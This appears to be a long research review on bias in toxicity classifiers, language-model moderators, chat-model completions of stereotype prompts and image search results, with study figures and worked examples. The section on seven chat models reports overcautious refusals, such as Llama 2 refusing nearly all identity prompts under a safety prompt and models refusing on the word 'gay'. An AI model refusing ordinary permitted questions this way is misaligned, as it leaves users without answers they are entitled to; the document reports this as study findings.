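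Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving its versions fixed numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study the classifier after it closes. Researchers cannot fully explain its biases, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or exactly how they worked.

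### Language models as moderators

Many platforms are replacing classifiers like Perspective with large language models, which can follow a written moderation policy. These models misclassify fewer simple sentences that contain identity words, but they still make serious errors with other kinds of language.

In 2024, just before this change, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). Words such as "gay" and "jews" were still among the strongest causes of false positives. In one test with 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's text moderation service labelled 385 toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

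Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. They used 421 sentence templates, each with versions about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Most differences in false positives between groups disappeared when the comparison used identical templates. On the full test set, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless text about Black people, against 3.6% or less for every other group, but eight of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the set included for only some groups.

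The clearest remaining bias was in the hateful sentences that the models missed. Two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For example, Hy4 Preview treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song could compare its explanations for 30 templates where it missed hate against women, and they found this kind of contrast in 22. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, but its labels clearly differed.

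Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The two gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes could be due to chance. The definition also made Hy4 Preview miss more hate against immigrants. It did not mention immigration status, and the model sometimes gave that omission as its reason. All four models had scored above 95% on overall accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless text, so that measure alone would not have revealed these problems.

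Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because a word once used only as an insult can express affection or pride when members of the targeted group use it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight systems, four built for moderation and four general language models, 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs. They measured how well the systems' answers agreed with the majority view of raters from the relevant communities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black Americans, where nearly every score was below zero. WildGuard, a moderation system designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

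These results need some caution. The general models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. The raters also often disagreed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the ratings, report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that agreement between members of the same community was only 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is again chance. A model can hardly match a community's judgment when its members don't share one. But this disagreement doesn't account for WildGuard's failure to make any distinction at all.

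The recent evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to prefer standard American English even when continuing a passage written in African American English. This suggests that the models handle the dialect poorly, but the study did not test whether they would flag it as abuse.

### Whether groups should have different thresholds

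A higher threshold for flagging text means fewer false positives but more missed abuse. Perspective was an extreme case in the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues. On ToxiGen, a collection largely of subtle, machine-written hate speech, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it often scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but produced more false positives.

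If a classifier scores one group's comments too high, no single threshold suits everyone. In this invented example, each category contains 100 comments.

| Threshold | Harmless comments about the group flagged | Abuse of the group missed | Other harmless comments flagged | Other abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for all comments, the website flags harmless comments about the group six times as often as other harmless comments. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for all comments flags fewer harmless comments about the group, but misses 30 of the abusive comments that aren't about the group. Using 0.7 for comments about the group and 0.5 for the rest gives both sets the same error rates. With real data, separate thresholds can usually equalise false positive rates or false negative rates, but not both.

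The main argument for separate thresholds is that the same score can mean different things for different groups. Ghimire argues that a seemingly neutral threshold turns a biased score into discrimination. A Perspective score of 0.7 also did not mean that 70% of comments with that score were abusive, so applying a threshold of 0.7 to everyone was not especially fair. And a website can change a threshold immediately, even without access to the model or its training data.

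The main drawback of the change affects the group it is meant to help. In the example, raising the group's threshold spares 25 harmless comments but lets through seven more abusive ones aimed at its members. Some members may think this a bad trade-off, and Chance and colleagues found so much disagreement within communities that no single threshold is likely to represent a whole group's wishes.

Separate thresholds could also help abusers. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) warns that people could manipulate identity cues to evade a detector whose sensitivity varies with identity. Under the example's rules, someone might add the group's name to an insult about something else to get the more lenient threshold. Websites would also need a rule for comments that mention several groups, and would have to recheck their thresholds whenever the model changed.

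It also matters whether the threshold depends on the group a comment mentions or the group its author belongs to. Software can usually find a group's name in the text. To adjust the threshold for dialect or reclaimed slurs, the website would need to know or guess the author's identity, which means collecting sensitive information about the people most exposed to abuse. Many of them would reasonably object to having their race recorded, even if the purpose was to moderate them more fairly.

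No threshold can help much if the classifier gives harmful and harmless uses of a term similar scores. When Chance and Chang told the moderation model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts but became more likely to miss real abuse. They conclude that the model had not become better at telling the two apart.

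Separate thresholds therefore make most sense for bias tied to identity words, if the classifier ranks comments about each group well by toxicity and the website has measured both kinds of error. For reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang recommend human review, which is slower and more expensive but can consider context.

Even when moderators read every comment, a biased score can affect people by changing the order of review. Dixon and colleagues imagine a website where moderators review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of comments containing "gay", those comments would appear sooner and everyone else's would be delayed. If the moderators instead published all the comments in one batch, the same bias might make no difference to the people who wrote them.

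## Language models given the same autocomplete prompts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. Researchers have tested language models with the same unfinished questions that auditors type into search boxes, such as "why are [group] so". These tests have become more relevant to search since Google introduced AI-powered suggestions.

Like autocomplete, a language model estimates which continuations are likely. DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) explains that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, writes one word at a time. It estimates how probable each possible next word is and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. Neither this procedure nor ranking queries by popularity penalises insults.

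Language models differ from search autocomplete mainly in their training data. GPT-3 was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia, not on a query log, so it can complete a question that nobody has searched for and rarely returns the empty list that search auditors treat as a sign of suppression. Developers of chat models also add a second stage, often called safety training, which trains the model to refuse some requests and answer others more carefully. This makes the model less likely to write a bad suggestion, whereas a search filter removes one after the ranker has produced it.

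### Do models hold the stereotypes found in search suggestions?

In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij used the roughly 2,000 stereotypes they had collected from search suggestions to test early language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They put the blank where the search engine had supplied its word and took each model's 200 most probable answers.

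Some words are probable whatever the group, so the researchers ranked the answers by how typical they were of the group:

typicality = log(probability of the word with the group named ÷ probability with the group hidden)

Suppose a model completes "why are parents so" with "happy" 3% of the time and "strict" 2% of the time. With "parents" hidden, "happy" stays at 3% but "strict" falls to 0.2%. "Strict" then scores the natural log of 10, or about 2.3, while "happy" scores zero.

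All the models reproduced some of the stereotypes from the search engines, and most were best at reproducing those about countries. The models may not have learned these stereotypes from searches, because books and news can repeat them too.

The researchers then trained five models further on 4,354 articles from each of five news sources, ranging from the *New Yorker* to Breitbart. The associations had already shifted after about 1,000 articles. RoBERTa's words for the police came to include "polite" and "loyal" after training on Fox News, but "cold" and "deadly" after the *New Yorker*. Training BERT on Reuters reduced the number of search-engine stereotypes it reproduced. The researchers chose the individual examples for their interest and warn against drawing firm conclusions about the newspapers.

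Training text was not the only influence on which emotions a model associated with different groups. Large and small versions of the same model had learned from the same text, but their associations showed little or no correlation.

### GPT-3 compared with Google

DisinfoLab, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, made an early direct comparison of a language model and a search engine. It entered 265 openings, such as "women should" and "how do Christians", into both GPT-3 and Google and collected 3,290 completions, half from each.

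| Subject | GPT-3 completions judged biased | Google completions judged biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55.37% | 41.87% |
| Sexuality | 60.58% | 45.26% |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 43.59% | 32.82% |
| Religion | 32.50% | 16.07% |
| All | 43.83% | 30.15% |

The label "biased" covered much more than insults. Analysts counted a completion as negative if it promoted a stereotype (usually even a flattering one), repeated a falsehood, or linked a group with a topic "not intrinsically tied" to it. Under the last rule, "Can an Arab marry a Christian?" could count as biased, although someone might ask it for practical reasons. Two analysts coded every completion and settled their disagreements by discussion, which made the coding more consistent but did not narrow the criteria.

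The comparison probably understates the effect of Google's filters. DisinfoLab left out prompts that combined two identities, such as race and gender, because Google usually returned nothing for them. The filters' effect is clearer for Judaism, where the analysts judged 47.44% of GPT-3's completions biased but only 10.26% of Google's. At the time, GPT-3 only warned users about potentially contentious text, so these figures are weak evidence about current chat models.

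### Seven chat models and 171 groups

In their 2024 study, Leidinger and Rogers tested seven openly available models that had received chat or instruction training. They combined 12 question openings with 171 groups, which gave about 2,000 prompts, and let each model add a short continuation. They used four measures:

- **Refusal** is the percentage of responses that begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".
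- **Toxicity** is the number of responses that a classifier trained on ToxiGen, the collection of subtle hate speech, marks as toxic.
- **Sentiment** is how positive the wording is, from 0 to 100.
- **Regard** is how favourably the response presents the group, also from 0 to 100. A cheerful sentence can still belittle people, so regard can be low when sentiment is high.

The last three measures exclude refusals. The researchers ran every prompt twice, once alone and once with a safety system prompt, which is a standing instruction to behave responsibly that an operator places before the user's text. Each pair in the table lists the result without the safety prompt first.

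| Model | Refusal (%) | Toxic responses | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71.6 / 98.7 | 1 / 2 | 90.8 / 88.9 | 29.4 / 81.2 |
| Mistral | 62.0 / 45.2 | 6 / 3 | 83.3 / 88.1 | 21.8 / 42.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4 / 26.6 | 1 / 8 | 88.8 / 90.2 | 30.9 / 39.6 |
| Zephyr | 18.3 / 15.6 | 6 / 7 | 84.6 / 85.3 | 27.0 / 33.7 |
| Sailor | 8.4 / 9.5 | 12 / 60 | 87.9 / 65.7 | 36.2 / 26.8 |
| Starling | 7.0 / 24.3 | 0 / 1 | 91.4 / 92.9 | 40.9 / 47.7 |
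| Falcon | 0 / 0 | 162 / 222 | 48.3 / 39.9 | 12.4 / 7.3 |

Starling shows that a model can avoid toxic completions without refusing. It answered 93% of the prompts, and the classifier marked none of the answers as toxic. Falcon never began with a refusal and produced 162 of the 188 toxic responses in the runs without a safety prompt. It sometimes completed a question with a stereotype and then apologised for being unable to respond.

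The safety prompt improved regard for five of the seven models, although Llama 2 refused so often that its score of 81.2 is based on fewer than 30 responses. By Leidinger and Rogers's figures, the prompt reduced toxic responses only for Mistral, and the total across all seven models rose from 188 to 303. Their text, however, says that toxic responses decreased for every model except Sailor and Falcon.

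Prompts about peoples and ethnicities led to 75 toxic responses, compared with 30 for nationalities, 17 for gender and 14 for sexual orientation. The list contains 49 peoples but only ten sexual orientation groups, so those two categories had similar rates, about 1.5 and 1.4 toxic responses per group. Since most toxic responses came from Falcon, these differences may mainly reflect that model.

The models also refused prompts about peoples and ethnicities most often, followed by those about sexual orientation. They refused prompts about religion least often, though search engines suppressed these heavily. Several models consistently refused prompts containing the word "gay" but rarely refused those about bisexual or asexual people, which suggests their training had made them sensitive to particular words. Llama 2 refused prompts about white identities most often and refused those about Black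 women less often.

One test removed the chat template, the standard formatting that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Without it, a chat model works more like autocomplete. The number of toxic responses rose from 1 to 136 for Llama 2 and from 0 to 155 for Starling, but fell from 162 to 90 for Falcon, which had not used such a template in training. For the other six models, much of the benefit of safety training evidently depended on the chat format, so a search company could lose that benefit by using the same model to complete queries.

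The models were fairly small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers took only one response per prompt. They also acknowledge that their classifiers may react to mentions of certain identities alone, as toxicity classifiers often do.

### Stereotypes in current models

Leading models now score almost perfectly on BBQ, a standard bias test that asks questions about short stories involving people from different groups. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a multilingual version. A grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't say, so the right answer is "cannot answer". Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, answered correctly in Turkish but chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and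 Dutch. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, scores 99.7% on BBQ.

Models can pass this test and still write stereotyped stories. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 recent models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model invented the rest. The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together at least twice as often as expected. For example, if 4% of all characters but 12% of Jewish characters worked in finance, that combination would appear three times as often as expected.

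A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated the associations. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel considered harmful, and about 200 benign ones. Twelve of the 23 models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. A story about a Jewish banker isn't necessarily offensive on its own, so a filter that checks one story at a time would miss the pattern.

More capable models did no better. Telling the models to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so an English-only test would miss many of them. The UK panel, which was 90% white, may have failed to recognise some stereotypes from elsewhere. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial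 interest in finding such problems, but they published their data and code.

### Associations that surface only indirectly

Models that avoid a stereotype when a prompt names the group may still use it when the prompt only hints at the group. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replaced group names with clues, such as "has wrinkles" for an old person or "prays namaz" for a Muslim. They kept only clues that human raters reliably connected with the group. In ambiguous stories, where the right answer is "unknown", they calculated bias as follows:

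bias = share of questions answered with a guess × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model guesses on 70 of 100 questions and 49 guesses fit the stereotype, its score is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. A score of zero means that the model never guesses or that its guesses favour neither side.

| Model | Bias with the group named | Bias with the group only hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 0.05 | 0.31 |
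| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The gap is large for the open models but small or absent for the three commercial models, which Vedula and colleagues tested on a smaller set of 600 questions. GPT-5-mini guessed much more often when the prompt gave only clues, but its guesses fitted the stereotype only slightly more than half the time. Irrelevant statements such as "has a blue pen" caused few mistakes in the open models, so the social clues probably caused the bias.

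Among the open models, indirect bias was highest for caste, at 0.60, and lowest for gender. A safety instruction reduced the average from 0.31 to 0.13, and five worked examples reduced it to 0.06. Caste bias was still 0.23 with the examples.

Word-association tests also reveal indirect bias. The model pairs each word in a list with one of two groups, for instance by assigning words about careers and families to "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested whether models show less bias if they reason step by step before answering. Reasoning reduced the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but reasoning may not explain the whole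 gap because these are different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

Apsel and Jones found no such reduction for words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which tends to appear near words for bad things. Reasoning therefore seems to help models avoid recognisable stereotypes without weakening learned associations in general. The test forces models to make a choice that users seldom ask for, so a high score does not measure how often a model would produce a stereotype in ordinary use.

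*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar split. Models showed no bias when asked directly, but in word-association tests they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 inferred limited education or a working-class background from African American English. That study used only 15 sentence pairs, and the models rated speakers of each dialect about equally likely to get into trouble.

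*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that safety training teaches models to give the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place. The results for open models support this view, but the commercial models in *ImplicitBBQ* fit it less well, since two of the three showed slightly less bias when the prompt only hinted at the group.

### Do developers fix the most embarrassing problems first?

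Leidinger and Rogers argue that developers are repeating what search companies did when they patched suggestions after bad publicity. In their view, safety training focuses on legal liability and obvious abuse and neglects stereotypes. Meta's account of Llama 2, for example, lists criminal activities, hateful or harmful content and unqualified advice as its priorities. The main collections of model tests they reviewed did not cover stereotyping.

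Their results only partly fit this argument. As expected, the models refused most often on race and sexual orientation, two categories over which search companies had received a great deal of bad publicity. But these categories also had the highest rates of toxic responses per group, so any patching had been incomplete.

The 2026 studies suggest that attention from researchers may matter more than legal risk. Vedula and colleagues cite a survey that found about half of research on bias in language models concerns gender, and gender had the lowest indirect bias in their own test. Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to rate the harm of the associations on a five-point scale. The models' ratings were 0.12 points higher than the human panel's for gender, but 0.13 to 0.31 points lower for several other characteristics, including age, religion and income. Many countries ban discrimination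 by age and religion, so developers worried mainly about lawsuits would have reason to make their models more cautious about those characteristics.

Gender was also one of the categories that search engines protected least, so developers of language models have not simply copied the search companies' priorities. None of these studies can establish motives, but developers may concentrate on overt abuse partly because it is easier to define and detect than a pattern spread across thousands of stories.

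### Switching off neurons

If a few parts of a model caused its stereotypes, engineers could remove those parts without retraining the model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) tried this with two small models, GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each neuron in a model produces a number as the model processes text. The study looked for neurons that caused stereotypes and switched them off by setting that number to zero.

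D'Souza first found neurons that responded much more strongly to stereotyped sentences than to other sentences. Switching them off one at a time had almost no effect, and in about half of cases it made the stereotyped sentence more likely.

In a second experiment, D'Souza trained a separate classifier to recognise stereotyped sentences from the models' internal activity. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Removing the most informative 5% or so of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. D'Souza then switched off the most informative neurons in the models themselves and measured how often each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, where 50% means no preference. The figure fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama.

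D'Souza argues that the models carry the same information along many parallel routes. The stereotype signal is already present in the embeddings at the start, so it can bypass the switched-off neurons. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a thesis that tested two small models on a single test collection. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, also show that comparing two sentences is often unreliable, because expressing the same stereotype with a different attribute can produce a contradictory preference.

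*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that only one to three neurons were consistently active for each stereotyped relation and that suppressing them reduced stereotyped output. The results may differ because the neurons were chosen differently. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, point out that the earlier paper's method selects neurons that push towards a particular stereotyped answer. Their own method selected neurons that reacted when a prompt changed from, say, "man" to "woman", whether they pushed towards the stereotype or against it. Switching off up to 40 of these neurons in Llama 3.2 sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it, while the model kept 99.49% of its general abilities on average.

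Finding where a model represents a stereotype also does not show where to intervene. Tumurchuluun and colleagues studied three somewhat larger models and found that stereotype information was easiest to detect in the middle layers but affected the answer most in the final layer. When they switched off features (patterns of activity across many neurons), some removals again reduced bias while others increased it. Only 6% to 18% of the features they tested had consistent effects across languages, so a correction developed in English might fail in Spanish.

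Some biases may not be confined to a small part of a model that can be removed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that a model's internal information about race could change its credit decisions, but a search for individual features that represented race found none. Either the information was spread across many features or the search tool was too coarse to separate individual features.

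## Stereotypes in image search and their effect on viewers

Stereotypes in image search usually lie in the whole page of results rather than in any single picture. Researchers have counted who appears in these results and run experiments to test whether the results change what people believe.

### How an image search engine chooses pictures

Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016) explain in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* that image search engines index pictures by the content of the pages where they appear. This content, which can include captions, headlines and nearby paragraphs, supplies many of the words an engine uses to describe each picture. The engine finds pictures whose text matches a query and ranks them, and the ranking can draw on earlier users' clicks. An engine can also use embeddings to compare the pictures themselves with the query or with one another.

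Each step can favour a stereotyped picture. Caption writers tend to mention a person's race or gender when they find it unusual or relevant. They may caption a picture of a woman repairing an engine "female mechanic" and a similar picture of a man just "mechanic", which matches the query "mechanic" more closely.

Clicks can then widen the gap. Douglas Guilbeault, who studies organisational behaviour, told Stanford University (2024) that when people click on pictures of female nurses or male bankers, similar pictures become more likely in later searches. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) suggests that people would favour pictures showing an occupation's majority gender. In an experiment, participants saw eight pictures of people in an occupation and chose one for an imaginary business presentation. The study's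 estimates, which allow for how competent or professional each person looked, imply that in a job where one gender holds 90% of the posts, participants had roughly twice the odds of choosing a given picture if it showed that gender.

Image search engines can add to stereotyping when they compare the pictures themselves. If most of the popular pictures of engineers show men in hard hats, an engine that ranks pictures by their similarity to those will place another man in a hard hat above a woman at a desk.

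Image search results also depend on the language of the query. Magno and colleagues searched for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in the official languages of 42 countries on Google and 22 on Bing. Countries that shared a language got many of the same pictures, while other countries had almost none in common. When the researchers limited the searches in English- and Spanish-speaking countries to local websites, the overlap nearly disappeared, and the share of Black women rose for almost every search in Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia. The unrestricted results had come partly from websites in countries with different populations. The researchers used software to estimate each woman's race from her face, so the direction of the changes in racial shares is more reliable than their size.

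### The "three black teenagers" search

In June 2016 Kabir Alli, an American teenager, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three black teenagers" brought up mostly police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" brought up smiling young people in stock photographs. Twitter users shared the post more than 67,000 times, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Google defended its image results much as it had defended autocomplete, saying that they reflect what is on the web. HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* quotes the company as saying that this includes how often types of images appear and "the way they're described online".

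The remark about descriptions suggests that the results may have differed because of how images are captioned. News reports about arrests often give the number and race of the suspects beside their mugshots, but families rarely caption a holiday photograph "three black teenagers". Companies that sell stock photographs do list such details, because customers search for them. The engine may have matched the words correctly in both searches and still produced a degrading contrast. If so, the results reflected the small part of the web that describes teenagers in those words, which is a poor guide to how the web as a whole portrays them.

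Alli said he did not think Google was racist but felt it should have more control over such results. The Guardian opinion article *The 'three black teenagers' search shows it is society, not Google* (2016) blamed society. The two views are compatible. Prejudice in news coverage may explain why the mugshots were available, but Google still decided how to rank them and whether to intervene.

News coverage of the controversy soon displaced the results that people had complained about. NDTV reported that both image searches showed montages from news stories about it. A video search for "three white teenagers" also returned news clips, but the same search with "Asian" instead of "white" still returned dozens of links to pornography.

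### Occupations compared with the workforce

Kay and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of image results with labour statistics. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, and three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label, because, for example, many firefighters were dark silhouettes, hairdressers usually appeared with clients, and "dishwasher" mostly produced machines. They compared the remaining 45 occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

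Women were slightly under-represented. In an occupation where half the workers were women, the researchers' model predicted that women would appear in about 45% of the pictures. Jobs dominated by one gender also looked even more so in the results, which the paper calls a "slight exaggeration" of stereotypes. Both effects reduced women's share of the pictures in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones. The evidence for exaggeration was weaker, because the test comparing models with and without it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

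Search results for individual occupations could differ much more from the statistics. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) cites the example of authors, where women made up 25% of the people in the results but 56% of the profession.

Counting men and women also doesn't measure how the pictures portray them. Kay and colleagues found that many of the women in their image results for construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction, which they call the "sexy construction worker problem". Across occupations, raters found people of a job's majority gender slightly more professional-looking and less inappropriate. Some of that difference may come from the raters' own stereotypes.

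Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. In August 2020 they collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 categories of people, such as "physicist" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all faces male). Across 685 occupations, the average score was 0.15 for the images (about 42.5% women) and 0.08 for the workforce (about 46% women), so the images again modestly underrepresented women.

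The study's other main comparison was between images and text. Across nearly 3,000 categories, the average score was 0.14 for Google images and 0.03 for text from Google News. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a sentence can mention a doctor without giving a gender but a photograph of a face usually suggests one. The scores also measure different things. The image score is based on counts of faces, while the text score uses embeddings to measure how closely a word is associated with women or men, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results with other ways of rescaling, but the comparison with the workforce is easier to interpret.

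*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reused the 2020 Google images and found that the women in them looked younger than the men, a distortion that counting men and women would miss. US census data showed no systematic age difference between working women and men. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but the men looked older in Google's pictures. The labellers' assumptions cannot explain the whole pattern, because women were also younger than men, by 5.35 years on average, in a separate collection of Google photographs of celebrities whose ages were known.

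### Choosing a baseline

An auditor has to decide what unbiased image results would look like before calling the actual results biased. Suppose a search for an occupation returns 100 pictures, 30 of them of women, while women hold 25% of the jobs in that occupation and appear in 35% of the relevant pictures on the web.

| Baseline | Women expected in 100 pictures | Verdict on a page with 30 |
|---|---|---|
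| The workforce | 25 | 5 too many |
| An equal split | 50 | 20 too few |
| Pictures on the web | 35 | 5 too few |

Comparing results with the workforce tests whether they give an accurate idea of who does the job. But a search engine that passes this test may still discourage women from a profession that has long excluded them. An equal split avoids that problem but misrepresents the present workforce. The third baseline isolates the ranking's effect, but it treats prejudice already on the web as correct. It is also the hardest to use, because outsiders can rarely collect all the pictures that an engine could have shown. Kay and colleagues did not determine whether the bias they found came from the available pictures or from Google's ranking.

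The first two baselines nearly agree for the US workforce as a whole, where women made up 47.1% of employed people in 2025, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). They can differ widely for a single occupation, so *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) judged the same image results against both. Kay and colleagues took no position on which baseline was right. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but that he wanted them to choose consciously.

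In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched Google Images in 56 countries for the name of each parliamentary chamber followed by the local word for "person". On average, women made up 29.2% of the people in pictures for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers. Both figures are far below an equal split but slightly above women's 26.7% share of seats in parliaments worldwide.

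The average combined errors in both directions. Women's share of Google's image results was significantly lower than their share of seats for 20 of the 84 chambers and significantly higher for 21. The US Senate was in the first group, with a shortfall of 5.8 percentage points. The study found no significant difference for the other 43 chambers, including the US House of Representatives.

Rohrbach and colleagues ran these searches in August 2023 and repeated them for 11 countries in March 2024. Their study appeared in May 2026 and the study of age appeared in October 2025, but neither shows what Google's image results look like now.

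Labour statistics provide no baseline for some queries, such as "person", but an equal split is a natural standard for that query because about half of all people are women. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each country they studied. Men made up around 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. Countries with greater gender inequality tended to have more men in the results, both in an initial sample of 37 countries and in a second sample of 52 three months later.

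That pattern fits the idea that image results reflect inequality in society, but it does not establish the cause. Magno and colleagues found that countries with a common language share many pictures, so Vlasceanu and Amodio had fewer independent cases than countries. The results were also only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.60 between the first and second sets of results for the 30 countries in both samples.

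### Experiments on viewers

The size of the effect on viewers seems to depend heavily on what they already know. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later the same people saw image results with a manipulated share of women and immediately estimated again. In percentages, the average relationship was:

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

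Someone who first guessed 40% would, on average, answer about 41% after seeing a page with 25% women and about 45% after seeing one with 75%. The paper summarises this as a shift of about 7%, and *Representativeness and face-ism* repeats the figure. The answer would shift by seven percentage points only if the pictures changed from all men to all women, so the figure is easy to misread. The small effect makes sense because people's first estimates were already quite accurate, so they had little reason to trust one page of pictures over their own guess.

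Vlasceanu and Amodio found a much larger effect with jobs that participants knew almost nothing about. They showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure trades, including perukers, who make wigs. The people pictured were 90% men for some trades and half men for others. Before seeing the pictures, participants mostly expected people in these trades to be men. Afterwards, they thought a person in the trade was more likely to be a woman in 58% of cases if the pictures were balanced, but in only 31% if the pictures mostly showed men.

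The participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for each job. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing balanced pictures. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, pictures mostly of women led participants to favour women.

These are large effects for a single viewing, but the experiment was designed to isolate the influence of the pictures. A person who has never heard of a peruker has little besides the pictures to go on, whereas an actual employer would have CVs and interviews. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured the choices immediately, so the experiment does not show how long the effects last. They describe the work as a "proof of concept" and acknowledge that real decisions are often more complex.

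In a 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google in a more realistic search test with familiar occupations. One group looked up 22 occupations and uploaded pictures of each, another did the same with text from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

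The researchers measured how far each rating was from zero in either direction. Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 in the picture group and −0.32 in the text group. But participants in the picture group gave their rating just after choosing a picture of a particular person, so some may have been thinking of that person more than of the occupation in general.

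Participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but the immediate difference between the picture and text groups was small enough to be due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results "suggestive", partly because researchers dispute the test's reliability. The three-day result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting effect, and the test does not measure participants' stated beliefs.

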